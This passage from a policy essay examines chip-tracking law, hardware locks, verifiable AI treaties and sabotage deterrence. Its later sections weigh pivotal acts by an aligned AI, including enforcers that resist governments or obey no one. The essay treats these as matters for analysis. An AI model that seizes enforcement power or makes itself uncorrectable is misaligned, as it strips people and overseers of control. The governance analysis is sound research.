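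The mechanism could be outside the chip. Periodic visits by auditors would count, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as another option. The strictest option is a signal that shows where the chip is. The Commerce Department, which held up the rule on rented chips for a year, would choose among these options. An August 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) was firmer because it required a mechanism that "permits location verification".

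Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, reasonably objects to the word "periodic", because owners who know when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Nuclear inspectors rely on short notice for this reason. The wording also does not seem to cover chips that are already abroad and stay where they are.

The committee's text rules out requiring a kill switch, a feature that lets someone disable a chip remotely, so the act goes no further than reporting. Expiring licences and flexHEG's ability to halt a run would need a different law, which would presumably be harder to pass.

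Even reporting requirements met industry resistance. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's account of an MIT Technology Review interview. The representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed the remark, so the claim rests on Foster's memory. If he is right, engineering was never the main obstacle.

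The Chinese embassy also objected in July 2026, when senators were preparing to add the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. It warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The Chip Security Act's prospects improved abruptly on 3 December 2026, when Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills in the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that Scott had not signalled support for them before. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his was the last approval they needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But a year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure, the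 Gain AI Act, removed from that year's bill. The Chip Security Act was still not law on 5 December.

If the bill passes this month with its one-year deadline intact, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. That would be 31 months after the bill was introduced, even though the mechanism only reports and the leading chipmaker reportedly considered it easy.

### The H20 dispute and Fleet Intelligence

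Buyers also influence whether a mechanism gets installed, and even a proposal to require one can make a chip suspect. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. The regulator cited calls in Washington for tracking features in exported chips, although Congress had not passed any such requirement.

Nvidia denied the charge, saying in a statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It argued that hackers could also use any hidden way into a chip. Critics had made the same argument against the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s.

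The security argument is serious because a switch that can stop every AI chip in a country is a very attractive target, and the chips' owners must trust whoever holds the key. FlexHEG's designers try to answer it by keeping nothing about the system secret and opening it to outside audit. That might reassure buyers who worry about hidden functions, but not those who object to the declared function. Buyers with a domestic supplier can buy from it instead.

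Nvidia was more willing to report locations. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, though the company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software estimates location from server data and communication delays.

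On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States, which are newer cloud providers that mainly rent out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. These companies will use the tool to show the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. By the time of the announcement, it covered more than 100,000 chips. That is a modest number, since the $4 billion that Megaspeed reportedly spent would have bought about as many at an assumed $40,000 a chip.

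The requirement came three days before Huang was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee and two weeks after the government announced its rule on rented computing power. It does not contradict what Nvidia said in 2025, because Fleet Intelligence is a reporting tool with no announced ability to switch anything off. But the requirement is not yet a technical lock, because it is a company policy that Nvidia could end with another press release.

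### Who keeps the mechanism working

Once a mechanism is in place, people still have to run it. A location check produces lists, and somebody has to investigate them. Suppose 100,000 chips report regularly. In a given month, 1% of them stop reporting because of faults, repairs or power cuts, and smugglers take another 50. The agency then has a list of 1,050 chips, of which fewer than 5% were smuggled. Unless it has staff to telephone owners and visit sites, it has little way to tell which ones those are, and the smugglers will soon learn that nobody is following up.

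Firmware also has to be maintained, because people will find flaws in it. On chips that accept only signed firmware, only the holder of the signing key can issue a repair. If chips stay useful for five years, the maker has to keep repairing them for five years, long after it has stopped earning anything from them. A government that has lost interest in the limit is unlikely to insist on this, and the limit might then fail because flaws go unrepaired.

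Licences need an issuer who checks the evidence before renewing them, and a tamper alarm needs a government willing to confront the chips' owner. Confronting the owner may be the hardest of these tasks if the owner is a large state.

Who holds the key matters even more. If the US Commerce Department held the only key to a system of operating licences, it could stop a data centre in Malaysia, but the Malaysian government could not stop one in Texas. As in Seip's remark about constitutions, the key would bind other people, in this case the customers of American companies, and leave the US government free to license a training run of any size, including its own.

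Such a key would still be useful to anyone whose main fear is that AGI will spread to many countries. It would do little to stop an American developer from building an unsafe AGI with its government's approval. FlexHEG could in principle bind the United States too, if changing the rules required signatures from several governments, but the United States would have to agree to that first.

### How much delay each mechanism buys

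Supporters reasonably reply that a lock only has to slow a reversal until support returns or other countries respond. It is therefore useful to compare how long each mechanism would delay someone who wants to remove the limit, which depends greatly on who that is. Nobody has yet tried to undo any of these mechanisms in practice, so the entries below are rough judgements based on how each would work.

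| Mechanism | Keyholder neglects it | Keyholder wants to drop it | Chip owner defies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Reports go unread | No delay | Early warning, but no delay |
| Expiring licence | Chips stop as licences run out | Days, to sign long licences | The rest of the licence, then the time to break the lock or find other chips |
| Limit on linking | Cap stays but weakens as algorithms improve | Weeks if it is in firmware, perhaps years if it is in the circuits | Time to break the lock or find other chips |
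| FlexHEG with one keyholder | Rules stay, flaws go unrepaired | Days or weeks, to sign new rules | Time to find other chips, if the enclosure works |

The mechanisms do little to restrain a government that holds the key. If a single government can update a limit, it can also use an update to switch the limit off, within weeks at most. Only a limit in the circuits themselves would delay it for years, and such a limit can't be adjusted as algorithms improve. The mechanisms work much better against owners who lack the key. A country without its own chip industry could take a very long time to find other chips.

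Escaping a hardware limit also takes fewer chips than installing one. The limit works only once nearly all the chips useful for frontier AI carry it, which would take 3.7 to 7.9 years on Petrie and Aarne's figures. Escaping it takes only enough unrestricted chips for one dangerous run, which Barnett estimates at 10,000 to 100,000. A government that controls a chip factory could make them without replacing its whole stock. It would need only one design without the limit, and it might still have the old one. Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years for adding flexHEG, and removing it would probably take no longer. A delay of one or two years could outlast a panic or a trade dispute, but not a hostile president's term.

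The best argument for starting anyway may be that it would let governments act faster later. If every new AI chip already contained a guarantee processor, even one that did very little, a frightened government could load a strict rule in weeks instead of waiting half a decade for the hardware. A short burst of political will, like the one behind the November 2026 rule on rented chips, could then be enough to install a limit. However, the next government could remove it through the same update system.

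## The case for a treaty that can be verified

A government that holds the only key to a hardware limit can switch the limit off whenever it likes. Sharing the key among several governments would prevent that, but each of them would first have to accept the limit. Supporters of a verified treaty think governments may be more willing to accept it than their behaviour suggests. On this view, their reluctance is partly a collective action problem, and reliable checks would ease each government's fear that another would sign, cheat in secret and reach AGI first.

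The claim here is that technology can create political will rather than replace it. There is some precedent. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford review by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of deals the superpowers could consider. One result was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

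### How much inspection is too much

Inspections could resolve rivals' fear that the other side will cheat on an arms control treaty, but rivals seldom agree to them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals avoid them because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to help an attacker.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and another tries to catch it. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and $\tau$ the chance that the other side detects it if it has not yet succeeded. The programme costs $k$. Success is worth $G$ more to the cheater than punishment would be, and $S$ is what the deal saves the two sides together, all of which can go towards rewarding compliance. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the deal can deter cheating if

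$$[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \lambda G-k.$$

The left side is the reward for compliance multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is what a cheater can expect to gain. With the invented values $S=10$, $G=35$ and $k=1$, inspectors need to catch at least half of the failures if a secret programme has a 20% chance of success per period, and about 93% if the chance is 30%. AGI looks like a hard case because the first state to build it might gain a great deal.

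That sets a minimum for inspection, and the inspected state's security sets a maximum, because an inspecting side that learns too much would do better to attack or arm itself than to keep the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This result is probably the best theoretical support for the treaty's proponents.

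The historical cases fit this fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could see them in the dockyards. They failed to limit aircraft. Factories could switch from civilian to military planes, so only inspectors could have checked compliance, and Britain refused inspectors partly because they would have seen how weak its forces were.

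In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, yet he kept obstructing inspections of his palaces and of the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power supply, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspections to find out could expose a company's trade secrets or an intelligence agency's work. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so entangled. They favour instead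 a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to make military AI recognisable.

Pessimism about verification seems most justified for limits on how armies use AI. Verifying a cap on the largest training runs takes less information, because an inspector only has to establish that no run has exceeded the compute limit. However, the same data centre may handle both training and military work.

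### Checks that reveal only the answer

The INF negotiators found a partial solution. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. In the second round, it proposed a sensor at a single missile factory. The sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted missiles. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still conceal some violations, but they judged the check good enough and much safer for both sides.

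In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that would keep a register of everything its chips do. A verifier would pick some of the declared work and repeat it in a second data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the register is probably accurate. With suitable safeguards, the verifier could learn whether they matched without seeing the model or the data. Scher and Thiergart call the shared data centre "a tall order", because each side must be confident that it leaks nothing to the other.

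They find a cruder method especially promising. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data freely among themselves but allow very little data in or out of the group. The connection could carry the text that a chatbot produces, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access and some monitoring, but they would not have to read the code.

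Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest using AI inspectors, which could examine confidential material and report only whether someone had broken a rule. This could remove the risk that a human inspector is a spy. But both governments would have to trust the AI and agree on who built it and what it could report.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI's staff think that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. The researchers want the halt to take effect before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, and to last for decades if necessary.

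The United States and China would lead the coalition. They need each other, since the authors estimate that an American pause alone might buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years. The rules depend on the size of the training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
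| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Developer reports the run in advance, with its code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned |

The draft's limit on training is strict enough to ban models that companies had already built when it appeared. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train its V3 model. The limit was set low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and to leave some margin for better algorithms.

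To enforce the cap, the coalition has to know where the chips are. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, list them and move them into such facilities. They would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. At full capacity, 16 H100s need about a week to perform $10^{22}$ FLOP. A forbidden run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would take them about two years, so small undeclared clusters would be of little use for cheating, at least with current algorithms.

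The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same compute. The authors think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, so interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protections could reveal much of it. Inspectors would also check that approved runs used only methods on an agreed list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

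A technical body would run the system, under a council that at first consists of the two leading powers. Either of them could veto its decisions. The veto would stop one government from raising the cap alone, but it would also let one government block a reduction. If algorithms improve despite the research ban, the thresholds must be tightened, and either government could refuse. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change them immediately, but only for 30 days without the council's approval.

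The paper argues that the agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments implemented it immediately, but acknowledges that the political will does not exist. It therefore proposes starting with less demanding steps, such as transparency and confidence-building measures, and moving to the full agreement as support grows. The technical assessment is more than a year old, and the paper warned that new AI methods or a wider spread of chips could make the plan less effective.

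### What inspectors can check today

The Oxford review conflicts with MIRI less than it first seems to. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many AI agreements with existing hardware, including agreements to pool resources for a joint project. States could also share knowledge or chips if the giver could accept the risk of misuse. But according to the review, states can't yet verify the regulation of computations in data centres, and would need about five years of serious effort before they could. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain hard to verify even then, largely because armies will not open the weapons to inspection.

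The two teams differ mainly in how much access they expect governments to grant. The Oxford team deliberately assumed the worst case, in which developers can train a model across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty must cover even secret military computing without exposing it. It proposes combining special verification hardware in data centres with a mutually trusted data centre for confidential checks. MIRI's researchers would instead start by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, and bring in less intrusive technology later.

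Scher and Thiergart explain that MIRI's approach could start sooner because physical access can often replace verification technology that isn't ready. Most of the methods they examined need years of research. If inspectors can't yet verify chips' locations remotely, they can visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras. One version of the flexHEG processor might take less than two years to design and test, and engineers would then have to fit it to existing chips, but inspectors could start counting almost immediately.

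Here political will makes up for what the hardware cannot do yet, which reverses the usual hope about technology. A government that lets foreign inspectors live beside its most valuable computers accepts a much heavier burden than one that lets a sealed processor send out a yes or no. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), unlike Scher and Thiergart, say in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that they do not assume political will and only want to set out what a pause would require. But those requirements include global chip registries and production limits, which governments would have to want.

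Research on verification can therefore make a treaty easier for governments to accept. Five years of good engineering might turn a demand that every government would reject into one that a worried government could accept. This supports the weak claim that technology reduces the political will needed to limit AGI proliferation. However, such research would help little if AGI is two years away, because AGI would arrive before the engineering was finished.

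Access also has limits. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. He also cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI, whose top level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and monitoring designed to catch active deception. The scheme's designers say this level is not yet feasible.

Inspectors would need to check thoroughly how chips are used, which is harder than counting them. At $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second per chip, a data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about $10^{25}$ operations in 30 days. A forbidden run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would use only a tenth of that. To rule one out, the owner would have to account for more than 90% of the chips' time, or more than 99% if a cheat could spread the run over a year.

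### Whether China could keep its side

Many treaty proposals rely on independent national regulators for much of the daily work. Chinese regulators answer to the government and the Communist Party, so they may find it hard to stop a project that powerful officials favour. Local officials are a further problem because they benefit from growth, and a leading AI company brings their province investment and prestige. During the campaign against smog that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors to protect their factories. Local governments might well protect a data centre in similar ways.

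A treaty may need competent inspectors with real access more than it needs independent regulators. In the same campaign, enforcement improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. China also lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect civilian nuclear sites, alongside national agencies that are not independent of the Party. Under MIRI's draft, an American inspector in a Chinese data centre could refuse to approve a run even if local officials wanted it to go ahead. The problem is not unique to China, as the US Commerce Department's reported delay over rented chips shows.

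The worry that China's national interest will change is harder to answer. While China depends on foreign chips and chipmaking equipment, it has a lot to lose by breaking a treaty, but the threat of losing those supplies will carry less weight as its own factories improve. That threat already carries less weight with the United States, which can keep its AI companies supplied more easily than almost anyone could cut them off. Both countries would need a continuing reason to stay in the treaty, such as a share in the benefits of safe AI or a lasting fear of unsafe AI.

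Political change can also help. Jane Vaynman's research shows that uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to the New Books Network's page on her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). A new leader in Beijing or Washington might sign a treaty that the previous leader had refused, though they might equally abandon one already signed.

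### After somebody cheats

If inspectors find that a treaty member has 50,000 undeclared chips, they can report it but cannot make anyone act on the report. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends checks on exported chips partly as a trial run for future treaties, and states that such checks detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" treaty violations because it wants to protect the agreement. If this is right, a government's attachment to a treaty can weaken its will to enforce it. Officials who have spent ten years building the coalition may prefer to treat the 50,000 chips as a clerical error. Better technology could strengthen the response by providing clearer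 evidence, which would make that excuse harder to defend.

Sanctions are the obvious next step, and MIRI's draft lists them early among its responses, along with diplomacy. They require many governments to accept lost trade for as long as the violator holds out, which could be years. They would probably work best against a country that has to import its chips. They would be much harder to sustain against China or the United States, as Washington's quick retreat over the H20 chip suggests. Sanctions may also be too slow, since a violator with 100,000 H100s could finish a very large training run before most parliaments had debated a response.

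The members could instead withdraw together and resume their own AI programmes. This takes the least political will of any response, because their companies would be glad to restart and nobody has to confront the violator. It is also close to the standard punishment in Coe and Vaynman's model, where a detected cheat loses the benefits of the deal and both sides go back to arming. The threat may deter a state that wants to avoid a race, but if it fails, carrying it out means starting the race that the treaty was meant to prevent. A government that believes superintelligence could kill everyone would see little sense in punishing a violator by racing to build it too.

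The remaining option is force. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this deterrence regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rivals would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and could escalate to open attacks. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the most extreme of these as physical strikes on the chips and power plants that frontier training needs.

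MAIM does not replace verification, because a state has to know about a project before it can sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues criticize treaties that have neither verification nor force behind them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, defends MAIM partly on the grounds that capable states would probably threaten AGI projects with sabotage anyway, so it is worth finding measures that make those threats more stable.

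Sabotage needs a different kind of will from sanctions. One government can carry it out in days, without persuading a coalition or keeping voters interested for years. A covert cyberattack may need relatively little courage, since a victim that can't identify its attacker will find it hard to retaliate. But the attack may only delay the project, and the attacker might have to repeat it or escalate. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would take more courage, because a leader would have to risk war over a training run whose danger nobody could yet demonstrate.

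*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM also requires the key decision makers to believe in it already, and that there may always be somebody who has not got the message. The paper also predicts that the deterrent will be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing what a dangerous project looks like. Somebody would have to notice each change and renew the threat, so this military deterrent has the maintenance problem too.

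Plans to use force could make inspections harder to negotiate. MIRI's researchers want chips concentrated in known facilities partly because that makes them easier to disable if a member breaks the agreement. But for a member that fears attack, the register of clusters is also a list of targets. The register would reveal little about the largest data centres, which are visible from space, but it would expose smaller sites and their contents. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this lowers the amount of inspection that a state can safely allow. A state might accept the danger if its rivals were equally exposed. Otherwise it has a good reason to keep some of its chips off the register, even if it doesn't plan to build a forbidden model with them.

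## The case for enforcement by an aligned AI

Treaty members still have to decide how to respond when one of them cheats, and a government that relies on threatening sabotage has to keep renewing the threat. Some researchers have considered leaving both jobs to an aligned AI, which would face no elections and could act without waiting for a coalition to agree. If this worked, it would come closer than any chip or treaty to fulfilling the strong claim that a limit needs no political will once it is installed.

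### The proliferation argument

The argument starts from the fact that aligning one AGI does not stop anyone else from building an unaligned one. A developer can make an AI harmless by keeping it weak, but a weak AI would not stop them either. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, points out that a sponge is also harmless, but building one does not prevent a careless company from destroying the world six months later.

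Meanwhile, the ability to build AGI spreads. GPUs, the chips on which developers train most AI models, are widespread, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky expects five more groups to become able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Barnett's figures show how this could happen. If the first dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train, and better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year, then about 11,000 of the same chips would be enough after two years, and about 400 after five.

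The next premise is that ordinary politics can't prevent AGI from spreading for long enough. In Yudkowsky's view, even if every powerful actor held back, this would only delay the danger, unless both hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. If the number of chips needed to build AGI fell from 100,000 to 400, the actors who had to hold back would grow from a handful of governments and companies to a great many organisations, any one of which could defeat the effort by refusing. The US government's failure to keep its chip policy steady, even against a rival, gives this premise some support.

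The conclusion is that whoever has an aligned AGI must use it to stop the others while there are still few of them. Yudkowsky's usual example of such a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", using tiny machines designed by the AGI to find and destroy the chips. He doesn't recommend doing this, but uses it as a placeholder because he expects every pivotal act he knows of to stay outside respectable political debate. He calls it a mild overestimate of roughly how much power a pivotal act requires.

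An AI that could burn all GPUs could also kill everyone, and *AGI Ruin* argues that any AI capable of a pivotal act would be this dangerous. The developers would have to get such a system right on the first critical try, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for "right" and would accept an AGI that did the job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A government asked to approve an AI enforcer would presumably want much better odds.

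Otto Barten, who works on reducing existential risk, accepts most of the premises but concludes that safety must come from regulation. He agrees that one aligned AI is not enough, because people are safe only if nobody can ever build an unaligned one. But the leading AI companies do not appear to be planning a pivotal act. Without one, governments would have to keep everyone except a few trusted companies away from advanced AI, even if those companies had solved alignment. Governments that could do that could also keep the trusted companies away from it, which would remove the danger without anyone having to solve alignment.

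Barten thinks effective regulation is more likely than solving alignment in time and then carrying out a successful pivotal act, though he admits that the odds are hard to quantify. But regulation also requires several steps, since governments would have to adopt it, keep it and respond to every serious breach for as long as the danger lasts. He shows that alignment alone does not solve proliferation, but he does not show that governments will solve it.

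Yudkowsky's and Barten's positions are closer than they look. Yudkowsky has since argued publicly that governments must track and restrict GPUs and large GPU clusters. When a reader suggested that an aligned AGI could help stop dangerous projects, Barten replied that this was realistic if a state used the AGI to enforce the law.

### How an institution could outlast its founders

An enforcer has to keep enforcing for a long time, and *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most careful account of how it might. The paper argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years. One of its examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, and a ban on unsafe AGI could work in the same way. The paper claims only that such institutions are feasible and leaves open how likely anyone is to build them.

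The founders' goal has to survive unchanged. A written law survives, but later officials and judges decide what it means in cases its drafters never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing an entire artificial mind that could judge new cases as the founders intended. Digital error correction would keep the stored mind exact, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents.

The institution must also carry out the goal faithfully. Human officials want status, safety and an easy life as well as what their job requires. AI systems could do all the institution's work instead. Engineers might design them to pursue the intended goal more single-mindedly, test them in many simulated emergencies and perhaps read their thoughts directly. This assumes that researchers have solved alignment. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that alignment could be solved with enough time and effort,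 but do not predict that it will be.

Even an AI that starts out aligned may change as it learns. For hard decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needs to know and ask for its judgement. It could also let many copies with slightly different experiences vote. Suppose each of 11 copies has a 10% chance of having drifted, independently of the others. The chance that at least six have drifted is

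$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{11-k}\approx 0.0003,$$

or about one in 3,400. The vote helps only with random drift, though. If the same experience misleads all the copies in the same direction, they will agree on the wrong answer.

Finally, the institution must be able to stop anyone from disrupting it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested economic and military dominance. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumber its opponents and watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution.

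| What the enforcer must do | Whose later will this would replace | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the goal | Officials and judges who keep to the limit's original meaning | The founders can specify a goal that gives sensible answers in new cases |
| Carry it out | Inspectors, regulators and soldiers who do the work | Researchers have solved alignment and can confirm it |
| Avoid drift | Overseers who notice and correct changes | Drift is random, or tests can detect it |
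| Prevent disruption | Voters and allies who defend the limit | The enforcer is already stronger than everyone who might oppose it |

The last assumption requires the most political will. The scenario in *AGI and Lock-in* begins with a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution and giving it the power to defend itself. That would take much more political will than signing MIRI's draft treaty, which MIRI already thought out of reach in 2025. Timing is also a problem. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that such institutions would be possible as soon as AGI exists, because the stabilising technology could take longer. Yudkowsky guesses that the leading developer might have only two years.

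An AI enforcer can also be designed to remain dependent on people. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution whose values follow certain people's decisions would be "stable in the face of everything but those people's decisions", so how independent an enforcer is from politics depends on whom it obeys.

### Who instructs the enforcer

If the enforcing AI obeys a government, officials no longer need staff to follow up a list of 1,050 silent chips, because the AI can check all of them by the afternoon. It can also keep lowering a compute cap as algorithms improve, which a lock in the circuits can't do. This would deal with most of the ways a limit fails through neglect. But the limit would still depend on the government's political will, because a new president who wanted to lift it would only need to tell the AI to stop, without waiting for a chip factory to retool.

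Several governments could share control, so that the AI stops only if all of them agree. This resembles a ruleset agreement, with the AI in place of the chips, and it needs the same founding bargain. That bargain might be harder to reach, because an AI that can disable a country's data centres is much more frightening to governments than a sealed processor that caps training runs. Some defenders of pivotal acts imagine this sort of arrangement, with limited AI systems that make an international moratorium easier to police. They deny that a pivotal act has to be unilateral.

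If the enforcer obeys a company, the company needs its government to tolerate the enforcement. Its data centres depend on a country's territory and power grid, and its staff can be imprisoned. The US government has already used an export-control order to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its leading models. A company that began destroying foreign chips would expose its home country to retaliation, giving the government strong reason to take control of the AI or shut it down. The company could prevent this only if its AI were strong enough to resist the government. The company would then in effect be the government, and enforcement would depend on the will of the company's board.

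An enforcer that obeys no one is the best candidate for the strong claim. Its designers choose its instructions once, and if everything works, no later election, lobbyist or coup can lift the limit. This moves the political decision to the designers, who make it when they start the system. Seip's remark about tying other people's hands applies here in an extreme form, since everyone outside the project would live under a rule they had no part in choosing. If the designers had made a mistake, nobody could correct it.

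Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps almost no one would create an ultra-stable institution whose goal they could not later change. Designers who worried about their own errors would probably leave themselves a way to revise its instructions, and the limit on AGI proliferation would then depend on whoever controlled those revisions.

In all three cases, somebody has to decide to build the enforcer and choose what it enforces, and everyone strong enough to stop the project has to let it go ahead. Even "burn all GPUs" requires many choices, such as what counts as a GPU. Engineers would find ways around an enforcer's definition, as Nvidia's engineers did with the American export thresholds. The designers could fix the definition, which would then go out of date, or let the AI revise it and rely on its judgement for decades.

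### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

Critch, who prefers a pivotal process, agrees that AGI is dangerous and that an unsafe project will probably cause extinction if the world lets every project continue. He objects to AGI developers planning to shut down rival projects by force, whether through hacking, hardware sabotage, mass propaganda or threats. He argues that the intention does harm long before anyone can act on it.

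Such a developer needs staff who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to work with it. As it grows, its staff will begin to distrust one another, because any of them might turn against the plan. If the team gets a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can react, and rushing will make mistakes more likely. Some staff will also leave and talk about the plan. Rival companies that hear of it will fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and will take more risks to get to AGI first.

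States could respond more forcefully than companies. Under the MAIM doctrine, rivals would sabotage a bid for AI dominance, and a plan to disable everyone else's chips would clearly be such a bid. Announcing the plan would invite an attack, and if rivals discovered that a team had kept it secret, their fears would be confirmed.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AGI companies having them. He thinks a company with alarming new capabilities could instead show those capabilities to influential outsiders and win support for regulation.

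One critic replied that Critch had listed the downsides of planning a unilateral act without comparing it with the alternative. The critic thought one group was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed in a pivotal act than all the major governments were to agree on one, even allowing for the hostility it provokes. The critic's example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Governments had not banned it, even though people had shown how frightening it could be and had proposed plenty of rules. Yudkowsky told Critch to get that research banned first, since it should be vastly easier.

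The comparison with gain-of-function research is fair, but it shows only that a demonstration does not guarantee regulation. The critic who raised it conceded about a year later that he deserved to lose at least some credit, because the world had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development than he had expected.

Others doubted that the intention matters much to the race, because companies already have enough reasons to hurry. One reply proposed a norm for people who never set out to perform a pivotal act but find that they can. If their AI could destroy all competing projects, they should infer that others are close behind and that existing regulation has failed, since it did not stop their own project, and they should then act. But a well-known norm is also an intention, so if every leading laboratory accepted it, each would have some reason to fear all the others.

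Another proposal addresses a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from ordinary to overwhelming ability within months or less. Its author thinks critics such as Critch tend to assume a slow takeoff. To make the project less threatening, the team would commit never to make anyone regret having supported it or having failed to oppose it. The team would also commit to obeying international law except where breaking it was absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. If others believed these commitments, they would need less political will to tolerate the project. But the AI would have to apply the commitments sensibly, which is much more than Yudkowsky's chip-burner has to do, and outsiders would need a way to check that the AI really followed them.

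Critch's case is stronger the slower the takeoff. If powerful AI arrives over several years, distrust has time to grow and rivals have time to react, but outsiders also have time to see the danger and pass laws. If it arrives in a few weeks, there may be little time for any of this. A team can't know in advance which it will face, so its intention to act will create distrust and provoke rivals before it learns whether the act is necessary.

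### How much time one act buys

A team that destroyed every GPU in the world would immediately become the enemy of every government. Governments would try to destroy the team and would then rebuild the chip factories, more hostile than before. One critic of pivotal acts concluded that the team would need an AI capable of defeating all the world's armies, and would then have to run the world or persuade existing governments to follow its agenda. Defenders agree that destroying the chips once would not be enough. They suggest hidden machines that keep destroying new GPUs, or persuasion that leaves governments content. Both proposals require permanent enforcement, and the second also requires political will, even if the AI creates it.

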